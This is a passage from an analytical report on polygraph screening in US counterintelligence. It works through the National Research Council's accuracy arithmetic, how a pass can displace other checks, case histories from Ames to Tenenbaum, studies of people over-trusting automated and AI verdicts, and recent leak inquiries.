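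Real programmes seem closer to the lenient end. The National Research Council cited a Defense Department report on 8,784 counterintelligence-scope examinations, in which 290 people, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. The Council inferred from this low failure rate that most serious security threats who took such a test would pass.

Both columns of the table assume an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. At 0.90, a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest employee nine times out of ten. The Council picked a figure higher than it thought the polygraph could reach, to show that the choice would be unattractive even with a test that accurate.

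It had several reasons to think the figure was too high. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which a volunteer lies about something recent and has little to lose. In field studies, some examiners already knew the evidence against the suspect, and researchers often had no independent way of telling who was guilty. Screening questions are also vaguer than questions about a crime, and a foreign intelligence service may train its spies to distort their polygraph charts.

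Polygraph practitioners argue that laboratory studies underestimate the test's accuracy, because real suspects have more to fear and react more strongly. The National Research Council found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence for this. It thought the published studies overestimated accuracy, but could not say by how much.

Under the Council's statistical model, a less accurate test would catch fewer spies if the same shares of honest employees failed. With an accuracy index of 0.80, which the Council used in some of its other examples, the strict test would catch about 58 percent of spies instead of 80 percent, and the lenient test about 7 percent instead of 20. The Council did not publish these percentages, but they follow from its model.

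### The likelihood ratio of a pass

A pass should lower suspicion only to the extent that spies pass less often than honest people do. The likelihood ratio of a pass measures this. It is the chance that a guilty person passes divided by the chance that an innocent person passes. If the ratio is 1, a pass carries no information, and if it is close to 0, a pass almost proves innocence. The Council's figures give these ratios:

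- Strict threshold: (2 ÷ 10) ÷ (8,392 ÷ 9,990) = 0.20 ÷ 0.84 = 0.24
- Lenient threshold: (8 ÷ 10) ÷ (9,951 ÷ 9,990) = 0.80 ÷ 0.996 = 0.80

Multiplying the odds of guilt before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. The priority list that included Ames had 29 people. Suppose investigators know that one person on such a list is a spy and have no reason to suspect anyone more than the others. Each person then has a 3.4 percent chance of guilt, or odds of 1 to 28. A strict pass multiplies those odds by 0.24, which leaves a chance of about 0.8 percent. A lenient pass leaves about 2.8 percent.

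| Chance of guilt before the test | After a strict pass | After a lenient pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 3.4 percent (1 in 29) | 0.8 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 25 percent | 7 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 19 percent | 45 percent |

Investigators can sensibly turn to the other 28 people first after a strict pass, but they have little reason to after a lenient one, because the person who passed is still almost as likely to be the spy as anyone else on the list. If the accuracy index is 0.80, the ratios rise to about 0.50 and 0.93, and a lenient pass is close to worthless.

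Ames was more suspicious than the average person on the list because he had unexplained money. If investigators had put his chance of being the spy at 25 percent, even a strict pass would have left it at 7 percent, about twice the starting figure for an average suspect. It is unclear which column fits his examinations better, but the CIA probably made them more lenient by retesting until a reaction stopped.

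A lenient threshold makes a fail more informative and a pass less informative. In the Council's example, failing a lenient test multiplies the odds of guilt by about 51, compared with only 5 for a strict test. An agency with a lenient test therefore has good reason to investigate the few people who fail, but little reason to be less suspicious of those who pass.

Several passes in a row lower suspicion less than one might expect. Two lenient passes would multiply the odds that someone is a spy by 0.64 if the results were independent, but they probably are not. A spy who is calm, well trained or good at explaining reactions will have the same advantage next time. The National Research Council thought Robert Hanssen would probably have got through three such tests in 15 years and done considerable damage without being caught.

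### What officials took a pass to mean

The National Research Council talked to polygraph and counterintelligence officials at several agencies, including the FBI, and reported a widespread belief that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. By the arithmetic above, a pass justifies far less reassurance than that. The Council advised agencies not to relax other precautions when one person or a whole workforce passes. Because its evidence for the belief came from conversations, the Council could not say how many officials held it.

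The way agencies organised their checks encouraged the same mistake. The Council observed that they did not normally investigate people further after they passed a screening examination. Doctors also use a cheap test to decide who needs a more thorough one, but they usually set it to catch most people who are ill and accept many false alarms. The agencies seemed to have set theirs to produce few false alarms, which lets more spies pass, and they then did not look further at the people who passed.

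Shortly before the Council reported, two commissions reviewed security at the FBI and the Energy Department's laboratories. They focused more on the harm a false positive does to an honest employee, and neither explicitly addressed the danger of trusting a pass. Employees who fail can complain, and the several hundred unresolved cases that once damaged morale at the CIA were hard to ignore, but a spy who passes has no reason to draw attention to the error.

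Correcting the belief that the polygraph is accurate may have a drawback. Employees who believe this are probably more likely to confess, and may be less likely to spy in the first place. The National Research Council accepted this but worried more about overconfidence among security officials, who take the test themselves. An agency would find it hard to teach these officials to doubt the polygraph while keeping its staff convinced that it works.

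### When a weak test does net harm

A test that catches some spies can still leave an agency worse off if passing results weaken the agency's other checks enough. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the polygraph catches a spy with probability *a*, and the other checks would catch a spy with probability *d* if there were no polygraph. A pass weakens those checks by a fraction *c*. If *c* is 0, investigators carry on as before, and if it is 1, they stop looking. As long as the polygraph and the other checks work independently of each other, the chance of catching a spy is:

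*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × (1 − *c*)

The polygraph contributes *a*, and the rest comes from spies who pass but whom the weakened checks still catch. Without a polygraph, the chance would simply be *d*. The polygraph therefore does net harm when the expression above is smaller than *d*, which happens when:

*c* > *a*(1 − *d*) ÷ ((1 − *a*)*d*)

Suppose 100 spies face a polygraph that catches 20 of them and other checks that would normally catch half. If a pass doesn't weaken the other checks, they catch 40 of the 80 spies who passed, for a total of 60. If a pass makes those checks 25 percent less effective, they catch only 30 of the 80, and the total falls to 50, the same as with no polygraph. If a pass weakens them any further, the agency would catch more spies without the test.

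This limit depends heavily on how good the polygraph and the other checks are.

| Share of spies the polygraph catches | Limit if other checks catch 30 percent | Limit if they catch 50 percent | Limit if they catch 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 18 percent | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| 20 percent | 58 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 80 percent | No net harm | No net harm | No net harm |

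A weak polygraph can do the most harm at agencies with good background and financial checks. If a polygraph catches at least as many spies as an agency's other checks, adding it cannot reduce the number caught, even if the agency stops investigating everyone who passes.

The limit is lower if the same spies tend to evade both kinds of check. Suppose the other checks would have caught 16 of the 20 spies the polygraph finds, instead of 10. If they still catch 50 of the 100 overall, they catch 34 of the 80 who pass. The polygraph then catches only four spies whom the other checks would miss, and that gain disappears if passes weaken the other checks by 12 percent. If the other checks would have caught all 20, the polygraph adds nothing and any weakening means fewer spies are caught. If the polygraph catches only spies whom the other checks would miss, the limit rises to 40 percent.

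A professionally trained agent may well be prepared for both the polygraph and questions about money. Montes passed her test and had no suspicious wealth to find. Ames also passed, but his bank records could have exposed him. An agency that relaxes its other checks after a pass can miss a spy like him. Two cases cannot show which pattern is more common. The National Research Council looked for studies of how much the polygraph adds to background investigations and other checks, and found none.

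The model overstates the polygraph's value in one respect, because it counts every spy who fails as caught. In the Council's strict example, 1,606 people fail, and investigators still have to find the eight spies among them. The Council understood that at the Energy Department, further investigation almost always cleared people who had initially failed, unless they admitted something. Ames reacted in both his examinations, but his examiners passed him.

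The model may be unfair in other respects. It leaves out people who confess or decide not to spy because they fear the test. It also treats every reduction in checking as a loss, although an agency might use the time it saves to check people who failed. A strict pass justifies some of that shift, so not every reduction is a sign of false reassurance.

### How patients respond to an all-clear

An experiment could measure *c* by giving investigators identical case files, adding a polygraph pass to half of them at random, and counting the records they asked to see. None of the studies below did this. They measured how patients, doctors and members of the public responded to test results and automated advice, so they give only indirect evidence about security officials.

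In *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (2018), Barnett, Weller and colleagues interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had developed bowel cancer within two years of a negative screening test. The test looks for blood in the stool and misses many cancers. In the British pilot programmes, 30 to 50 percent of the cancers in the screened population were found between screening rounds, although some had grown since the last test.

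Most of the 26 had taken the result as an all-clear. When symptoms appeared, many did not suspect cancer or think about the test. Some of those who did remember it said it had led them to play down their symptoms or put off seeing a doctor. One woman assumed screening would have picked up anything serious, so she decided she must have a fissure. But the interviews did not strongly indicate that the result was the main reason for anyone's delay. People also delayed for other reasons, such as a family holiday or caring for a spouse.

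These interviews have the same weakness as the official reviews of Ames and Montes. Everyone interviewed had received a reassuring result, later turned out to have cancer, and was explaining their behaviour after the fact. The interviews had no comparison group of people who had never taken the test. The finding that many forgot their result may not apply to a security office, which keeps the result in the employee's file.

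Other patients expected the effect to be small. In the focus groups described in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact*, many participants did not think a negative test would change their own behaviour, though they thought it might make other people slower to get help. Some admitted they might monitor their symptoms for a while, but expected to see a doctor if the symptoms persisted. These predictions may be wrong.

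Ames's 1991 polygraph was more like a test for a patient who already has symptoms, because investigators had a particular reason to worry about him. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed research on people who had seen a doctor about possible cancer symptoms and received an all-clear. It concluded that an all-clear could reassure patients too much and lead them to delay seeking help when symptoms appeared later.

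The interview study *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* found this happening months or even years after the original result. It also found that many patients worried they would look like hypochondriacs if they went back. The FBI agent who feared that Wen Ho Lee would sue had a similar worry. A clean result can make it embarrassing or risky to keep asking questions, even for someone who still has doubts.

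### Reliance on automated aids

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in the medical article *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into looking for other diagnostic information. This is close to displacement, since the other evidence is still available but fewer people look for it.

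Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice on 27 radiologists, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
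|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

This effect is large, and the people who showed it were professionals doing a version of their own job. But the radiologists saw the mammogram along with the suggestion, while an investigator who trusts a pass may never request the bank records. The radiologists had also seen a run of correct suggestions, which justified their trust. Security officials rarely learn whether a particular pass was right, so their confidence in the polygraph must come from something other than a record of correct results.

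Cancers are rare among people screened, as spies are in a workforce, and an aid that marks suspicious areas can mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed many cancers when the aid gave no mark or marked the wrong place. They missed 26 percent of cancers when the marks appeared automatically and 32 percent when they had to ask for them. But automatic marks led to more false alarms, 30 percent compared with 17 percent.

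In those experiments the marks drew people's eyes to one part of the image, which a polygraph result cannot do. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) instead tested a written message beside the mammogram about whether it might contain a cancer. Such a message is more like a line in a security file, and changing it affected how well people detected cancers.

Experience can protect people from bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as normal without AI and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal both times. This was a small study of false alarms, so it does not show that experts would also resist a false all-clear. The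 very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were clearly swayed by wrong suggestions of a different kind.

### How people respond to a lie detector's verdict

Experiments with lie-detection algorithms are closer to the polygraph because the algorithm also judges whether someone is honest. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and decided whether it was true. They knew that half the statements were lies and earned a bonus for a correct answer. Some got no help, some got the algorithm's verdict automatically, and some could buy it for five pence. The researchers withheld the verdict from a quarter of the participants, even if they had asked for it.

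| What the participant saw | Share who called the statement a lie |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19 percent |
| An automatic verdict of "true" | 13 percent |
| An automatic verdict of "false" | 40 percent |
| A requested verdict of "true" | 6 percent |
| A requested verdict of "false" | 85 percent |

People who were automatically shown the verdict followed it 87 percent of the time when it was "true" and 40 percent of the time when it was "false". The 87 percent overstates the effect of a "true" verdict, because most people would have believed the statement anyway. That verdict reduced accusations only from 19 percent to 13 percent. Von Schenk and colleagues did not test this difference, and a simple calculation puts it just short of conventional statistical significance.

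The result also does not show that people trusted the verdict too much. The algorithm labeled 19 percent of lies and 53 percent of true statements "true", so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 0.36. A participant who began with a 50 percent chance of a lie should have lowered that to about 27 percent, which made believing the statement the better choice. Participants did not know these error rates. Strikingly, they rarely made accusations even without the algorithm.

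The people who had paid for a verdict nearly always followed it, whichever way it went. Judging by the overall rates, those who would not have paid seem to have ignored the verdict when they got it. An investigator who has requested a polygraph, as the CIA's Counterintelligence Center did for Ames, may be more like the people who paid. However, only 54 of those people received a verdict of "true", and their only other evidence was a short text.

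Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a similar imbalance. They showed 373 people ten statements each, with verdicts from a fictitious AI on a 100-point scale from deceptive to truthful, and asked them for their own ratings on the same scale. Participants moved an average of 19 points towards truthful when the AI had judged a statement deceptive, but only 5 points towards deceptive when it had judged a statement truthful.

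The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 89 percent of the time and others that it was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The second group strayed further from the verdicts, but still moved an average of only 8 points away from a verdict of truthful. People may accept reassurance even from a poor test, or they might have rated those statements as fairly truthful without any AI. There was no group without AI to compare them with. Some changes were also larger than the averages suggest, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

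The participants in both experiments were members of the public judging strangers. They knew that some of the statements were lies, and those in the second experiment also read why each writer might have lied. But most people assume at first that others are honest, and a reassuring verdict lets them keep assuming it. Someone searching for a spy may be more suspicious from the start, though CIA officers were notably reluctant to suspect their colleagues. Loconte and colleagues also offered no reward for accuracy, and their participants lost nothing by accepting a lie.

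Telling people how inaccurate a test is can prevent some of the harm it causes. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts from an old television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. When the AI was right only 20 percent of the time, switching made participants significantly less accurate than they had been on their own, but only if they did not know its success rate. Participants had expected the AI to be much better than it was.

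This supports giving officials the polygraph's miss rate along with the result. But no agency knows the miss rate for real spies, so officials could get only a rough estimate like the Council's. The participants also had an accuracy figure for the specific transcripts they saw, which is far more useful than a general warning that tests can fail.

The effect of a verdict also depends on when people see it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed 597 people 20 clips from *Golden Balls*. In this television game show, contestants promise to share a prize and then secretly choose whether to share or steal it. An algorithm flagged four of the clips as very likely or very unlikely to end in a steal. Without flags, participants put the chance of a steal at 37 percent in the clips the algorithm rated very unlikely to end in one. Seeing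 a reassuring flag before the clip lowered their estimate to 27 percent. Flags that appeared after the clip had a much weaker effect.

The drop to 27 percent was about the right amount of reassurance, at least on average, because the algorithm had given those contestants more than a 70 percent chance of sharing and three in four flags were correct. The participants did not know how accurate the flags were, so this may have been partly luck.

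Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also listed 13 earlier studies of algorithmic advice. The advice influenced people in all nine studies where they saw it before making up their minds, but had little or no effect in the four where they saw it afterwards. Restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the places they wanted to visit largely ignored an algorithm's ranking, and risk scores had no net effect on how often judges imprisoned people or for how long. The studies differ in many other ways, so timing may not explain the whole pattern. But the inspectors and judges are a better comparison for investigators than people recruited online, because they were professionals with cases of their own.

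An official who finds an old pass in a file before forming an opinion is in much the same position as the viewers who saw the flag first. The agent who interviewed Montes in 1996 may have been in that position, if he read her polygraph report beforehand. The squad pursuing Brian Kelley had already made up its mind, and his pass apparently did nothing to change it. Ames fits the experiments less well, because the CIA's investigators had been suspicious of his money for more than a year when he passed. The experiments suggest that the result should have had little effect on them, but the Senate committee thought it had a considerable effect. The investigators may have trusted the polygraph more than viewers trust an unfamiliar algorithm, or they may have been less sure about Ames than their later accounts implied.

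## What polygraph screening catches and how agencies responded to the misses

Defenders of polygraph screening mainly cite the employees who confess during the interview and those who never spy because they expect a test. John Sullivan, a defender who gave polygraph tests for the CIA from 1968 to 1999, thinks the examinations are an effective way to screen staff when conducted properly, but that the CIA has often conducted them badly.

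### What people admit

In the late 1940s, the CIA began polygraph testing with employees who volunteered. More than 100 employees lost their clearances in the first year because of what came out during their tests, and the number of volunteers soon began to fall.

When Sullivan applied in 1968, the head of the polygraph unit told him that 8 percent of applicants who took the test were not hired, 92 percent of them because of information from the polygraph. The agency had never rejected an applicant or withdrawn a clearance without a disqualifying admission. The unit's head thought it better to let ten dishonest people through than to accuse one honest person of lying. Under that policy, a spy who admitted nothing would get through even if the charts suggested he was lying.

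Sullivan's later examples are mostly confessions too. Sharon Scranage, a CIA employee, took a routine test in 1985 and confessed to spying for Ghana after five days of testing and interrogation. A former New York state trooper who applied to the agency in 1993 admitted falsifying evidence in a murder case. In 1996 a new employee admitted that he had taken part in a bank robbery after passing his entry test and before starting work, which a background investigation might never have uncovered. All three went to prison.

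Some admissions had little to do with protecting secrets. Sullivan knew of seven cases in which the CIA offered an employee a polygraph to settle an accusation. Four of the accusations were about homosexuality. Five of the seven employees confessed. Two of those who took the test killed themselves.

### Why admissions do not make a pass reliable

People may confess because they believe the polygraph will expose them anyway, whether or not it can. Leonard Saxe, a psychologist who has studied polygraphs for decades, calls this the "theater" of interrogation, according to the Washington Examiner's *What are polygraphs and why is the Trump administration using them?* Confessions are good evidence that the interview is useful, but they do not show that an examiner can recognise a liar who admits nothing.

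The absence of a confession would be reassuring if most spies confessed. Suppose a fifth of spies confess and no honest employee makes a false confession. If someone finishes the interview without confessing, the odds that they are a spy are then 0.8 times what they were before, about the same as after passing the lenient test in the National Research Council's example. About three quarters of spies would have to confess for the absence of a confession to be as reassuring as passing the strict test.

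Nobody knows what share of spies polygraph screening catches. According to Sullivan, the first CIA employee to admit espionage during a polygraph did so in 1977, about thirty years after testing began. The agency may have had almost no spies in those years, or its spies may not have confessed.

### Harold Nicholson

Harold Nicholson is a better example for defenders of polygraph screening. Nicholson, a CIA officer, had been taking money from Russian intelligence since at least June 1994. He came under suspicion in October 1995 because of his polygraph results, according to the FBI's account, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy*.

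CIA examiners tested Nicholson on 16 and 20 October as part of a routine security update. A computer program that scored the charts put the probability of deception at 0.97 on two questions, one about hiding involvement with a foreign intelligence service and one about unauthorised contact with such a service. In a third examination, on 4 December, the program gave 0.88 on similar questions. The examiner noticed Nicholson taking deep breaths at the comparison questions, apparently to manipulate the test, and he stopped after a warning.

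The probability of guilt after a score of 0.97 depends on how likely guilt was before the test. If the scoring program assumed even odds, the score multiplies the odds of guilt by about 32. For an employee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, that raises the chance to about 3 percent. The score was a good reason to look at Nicholson's records, but not enough to draw a conclusion.

Investigators found from his records that he travelled abroad about twice a year and that unexplained money appeared in his accounts during or soon after the trips. He had also wired $12,000 to an Oregon savings account the day after his last reported meeting with a Russian officer in Kuala Lumpur. In June 1996 a surveillance team in Singapore saw him get into a car with Russian embassy plates. The FBI arrested him that November, 13 months after the first examination.

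John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence, and Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, presented the arrest as proof that the reforms after Ames were working. The Spokesman-Review reported that one of those reforms put a senior FBI official in charge of the CIA's counterespionage group, with broad access to the agency's data.

The polygraph probably led the CIA to start the Nicholson investigation earlier than it otherwise would have. Financial checks might have exposed him anyway, since he left an obvious trail, but no public evidence shows that anyone was about to check his finances. His case does not show that the CIA had solved the problem it had with Ames, who reacted on the first day of his 1991 examination but was calm on the second. Nicholson was still reacting in December, so his examiners never had a clean session that could have led them to drop the matter.

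### Edward Lee Howard

Edward Lee Howard's examination also worked, in the sense that it got him to admit drug use and criminal activity. He made the admissions in 1983, while the CIA was preparing him for a post in Moscow, and the agency fired him. He then turned to the KGB and later fled to the Soviet Union.

Sullivan lists Howard's case among the successes of the CIA's periodic retests. But by his own account, those retests covered only counterintelligence, and new employees were asked about their private lives in a separate test at the end of a three-year probation. Howard may have taken that test instead, or he may have brought up the drugs and crime himself.

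The 1983 test identified Howard as an unreliable officer before he reached Moscow, where he could have done great harm. It did not miss a spy, because he apparently wasn't one yet. But when the agency dismissed him, he still knew everything he had learned about operations against the Soviet Union. Nobody can say whether he would have betrayed the agency if it had kept him. His case shows that an agency needs a plan for people who fail, however accurate the test is.

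### Whether the test deters spies

Many employees told Sullivan that they had avoided misconduct because they knew they would face another polygraph. People may say this to please an examiner, but it is hard to imagine better evidence of misconduct that didn't happen.

More strikingly, Ames said he might not have approached the KGB in 1985 if he had expected a polygraph the next year. He had reason to respect the test. In his letter published by the Federation of American Scientists, Sullivan recalled testing two of Ames's own agents and identifying both as double agents, one of them a Czech trained to beat the polygraph. But Ames had little reason to expect a test, because the CIA had not given him one since 1976. If he was telling the truth, the agency lost a deterrent by falling behind its own testing schedule.

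The remark also suited Ames, since it put some of the blame on the CIA. And learning the date of his polygraph did not make him stop spying. Sullivan claims less for the test here than Ames does, writing that he knew of no security procedure that would have stopped Ames from starting.

The FBI spy Robert Hanssen, by contrast, told interviewers after his arrest that a meaningful programme of financial disclosure and analysis would have deterred him most, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). Both men were guessing about what they would have done, and Hanssen may have underestimated how much a polygraph would have worried him, because he never took an FBI polygraph while he was spying.

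### What the Senate recommended and Congress enacted

In November 1994 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the CIA improve its polygraph examinations. It said the agency should vary its technique and test employees at random, with little or no notice, instead of at regular intervals. Ames would then have had no time to write to the KGB for advice. The committee also said the CIA should plan examinations of suspects carefully, notify the FBI beforehand if a crime might be involved, and review how it trained and supervised examiners.

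The committee also recommended a "fundamental reevaluation" of the polygraph's place in CIA security. Since the agency could not rely on the test to detect deception, it would have to depend much more on background investigations, supervisors' reports, psychological tests and financial reporting. If employees with very sensitive access kept reacting to the test but admitted nothing, the committee wanted the CIA to investigate them further and, if doubts remained, to be free to move them to less sensitive work without prejudice.

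That would have given officials an option between trusting such people completely and firing them, but it applied only to people who reacted during the test. The committee proposed no similar rule to keep investigators from closing an inquiry because someone had passed. The closest was its recommendation that, after intelligence sources were lost, investigators systematically examine everyone who had access to those cases for signs such as unexplained wealth, without waiting for evidence against a particular person. If the CIA had done this in 1986, it would have found Ames's bank deposits regardless of his polygraph results.

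Congress had already acted by then. President Clinton signed new counterintelligence provisions into law on 14 October 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1995) lists the main ones:

- Agencies must tell the FBI immediately when they learn that classified information may have reached a foreign government.
- People who receive a clearance must sign a waiver that lets investigators obtain their financial and travel records under certain conditions.
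- Investigative agencies gained new authority to get those records.
- The President may require financial reports from employees with access to extremely sensitive information.

None of the main provisions concerned the polygraph. Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that they responded to the defects in the handling of the Ames case. He did not expect them to end spying, but thought they would make it easier to detect and prosecute (DeConcini, 1994, *Conference Report on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995*).

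Congress was strengthening the checks that had eventually caught Ames. But an official still had to decide to use the new powers, and in 1989 the CIA had failed to use a power it already had. The government has since removed some of that choice by replacing the five-year reinvestigation, for most cleared staff, with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security officials to anything new. These checks run automatically, so nobody can postpone them because an employee passed a polygraph, though officials still have to decide whether an alert matters. The checks would also do little to expose a spy like Montes.

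### Harsher tests at the CIA

The CIA did not use the polygraph less after Ames. According to Sullivan, it took the examiners' school away from the polygraph division, added layers of quality control and reassigned two of the people who had tested Ames. Examiners, now afraid of missing another spy, rarely passed anyone after a single session, and "inconclusive" was the finding they preferred. One manager ordered a second session for everyone, however good their charts were.

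Sullivan thought the trouble had started earlier. He recalled examiners in the 1980s being told that everyone who came in was lying and that an examiner who drew no complaints was not doing the job. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA Inspector General's finding that managers had softened the programme to avoid offending employees, though both accounts may be true of different managers or different years. Sullivan also reported that the CIA fired seven examiners in the late 1980s for rigging tests so that their subjects passed, which suggests that some examiners were too lenient.

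The stricter approach may have helped to catch Nicholson, whose examiners kept testing him instead of accepting an explanation. But according to Sullivan, it also led to more false positives and more people losing clearances without having admitted anything. He thought bad candidates found it harder to get through only because an honest person had "no better chance than a dishonest subject". If that were literally true, passing would be no evidence of honesty. He was probably exaggerating, but a test can become much harder to pass without becoming any better at distinguishing spies from honest staff.

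### More testing after Hanssen and Montes

The FBI had no mandatory polygraph programme for existing employees before it arrested Hanssen in 2001. In 2002 it started testing staff in its counterintelligence, counterterrorism and security divisions every five years, and the next year it added random tests. By 2005 the programme applied to all employees. The number of people subject to periodic or random testing, including some from outside the bureau, rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. The FBI carried out only 4,721 of these security examinations in four years, so people subject to testing did not necessarily take a test soon.

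The bureau expanded its financial checks at the same time. About 10,000 employees had to file disclosure forms in 2006, and the FBI hoped to reach all 19,000 with access to the most sensitive intelligence by 2008. It also improved monitoring of its computer systems. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General supported these measures and called random polygraphs a critical deterrent.

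By 2007 the FBI had also weakened its reinvestigations by no longer interviewing references and neighbours in most cases. Security officers still interviewed the employee and colleagues, but they received only the questionnaire the employee had filled in. The Inspector General wanted them to see all the relevant material. The public summary does not connect these changes to the polygraph, so they are not evidence that polygraph testing displaced other checks. They do show that an agency can add tests while losing independent information about the same people.

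Hanssen's was not the first case to lead to more testing.

| Spy | Known to have passed a polygraph while spying? | Change to testing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Boyce, a contractor's clerk arrested in 1977 | No | The CIA set up a branch to test contractors |
| William Kampiles, who sold a satellite manual to the Soviets | No | The CIA tested new staff again after three years |
| Aldrich Ames | Yes, twice | The CIA made its tests longer and harder to pass |
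| Robert Hanssen | No, the FBI never tested him | The FBI extended testing to all employees |
| Ana Montes | Yes | The Defense Department's Inspector General recommended testing more applicants |

Expanding polygraph testing was a reasonable response when the agency had not tested the spy, but it is harder to justify when the spy had passed, as Ames and Montes did.

After Ames, the CIA tested people more but passed them less readily, so more testing does not have to mean more trust in each pass. Congress also strengthened the financial checks. The misses led agencies to use the polygraph more, but the public evidence does not show whether the misses made officials more or less likely to treat a pass as conclusive.

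The Energy Department made the clearest cut in testing, after a scientific review. Congress had required polygraphs for some staff at the department's laboratories, and the National Research Council criticised this kind of screening in a 2003 report. The department first proposed to keep its programme, but in 2006 it stopped testing applicants and employees without a specific cause, except for random tests in some sensitive posts.

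### A disputed confession

The usual defence of the polygraph depends on examiners getting true admissions and recording them accurately. David Tenenbaum, an engineer at the US Army's tank command in Michigan, denies making the admissions that an examiner attributed to him.

Tenenbaum is an Orthodox Jew who speaks Hebrew, and his job involved working with Israeli officials. Between 1992 and 1996, colleagues and security staff reported suspicions that he was passing secrets to Israel. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Case of Mr. David Tenenbaum* (2008) found that the co-workers behind the first two reports had withdrawn or greatly softened their claims when questioned. Briefing slides for his managers in October 1996 repeated the claims but left out these changes.

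Officials then used a request to upgrade his clearance as cover for an espionage inquiry. Investigators interviewed him on 3 February 1997, and the FBI hoped the interview would lead him to volunteer for a polygraph. He took one ten days later, believing it was part of the clearance review. The examiner reported that he had admitted giving classified information to the Israelis over ten years.

Nobody recorded or watched the session, Tenenbaum signed no sworn statement, and the examiner's handwritten notes no longer exist. The Inspector General therefore could not determine whether the examiner had invented the confession, as Tenenbaum alleged.

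The Army suspended his access, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. A year later the US Attorney declined to prosecute because the evidence was insufficient. The Army revoked his clearance anyway, in February 2000. It restored the clearance in 2003 and raised it from Secret to Top Secret, which the Inspector General took as a sign that he had not improperly disclosed secrets. The Inspector General concluded that officials had treated him inappropriately and that his religion had been a factor.

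Tenenbaum was under suspicion before the polygraph, and prejudice probably did much of the harm. But the reported confession turned weak allegations into a criminal case, and he remained without a clearance for five years after prosecutors gave up. Officials can put too much trust in an adverse result as well as in a pass. A recording of the session would have helped to settle the dispute over the confession.

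The review also criticised the idea that Tenenbaum might "clear himself" through the process. A pass might have spared him a great deal, but it would not have been good evidence of innocence. The Army needed to resolve the original allegations by checking them.

### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

American agencies have long used the polygraph to look for people who leak to journalists as well as spies. In 2012 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, expanded counterintelligence polygraphs after news reports about secret operations against al-Qaeda and Iran. POGO's *Intelligence chief uses unreliable lie detector technology to plug media leaks* describes the policy.

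In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was using polygraphs to find the sources of leaks. The Departments of Homeland Security and Defense were doing the same, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). Salon (2025), citing The Washington Post, reported that Pentagon officials tested senior officers, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but stopped after an adviser complained to the White House. The tests produced no final report.

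The Pentagon soon returned to the idea. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported a plan for random polygraphs and strict nondisclosure agreements at its headquarters (excerpted in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers*). By September 2026 investigators had tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*), which has some 1,500 to 2,000 people (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks*).

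CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) described polygraph tests of some of the country's highest-ranking officers after the press published classified details about weapons stockpiles. It is unclear how far this group overlapped with the 50. Officials tested several dozen people that summer. One source said there was concern that someone might be working for a foreign service. Two sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media.

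A leak inquiry is in some ways a better use of the polygraph than routine screening, because it concerns a particular disclosure. If few people had access to the information, the chance that one of those tested is guilty is also much higher. But if everyone passes, the result is hard to interpret, because the leaker may have been outside the group or may have passed the test.

The National Research Council's example shows how little these results might settle. If investigators thought there was an even chance that the one leaker was among those tested, and everyone passed, that chance would fall to 19 percent with the strict test but only to 45 percent with the lenient one. The chance that 36 honest people would all pass is about 1 in 500 with the strict threshold, compared with about 87 percent with the lenient one. The examiners may therefore have used a lenient threshold, or they may have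 retested people until any reactions stopped, as Ames's examiners did.

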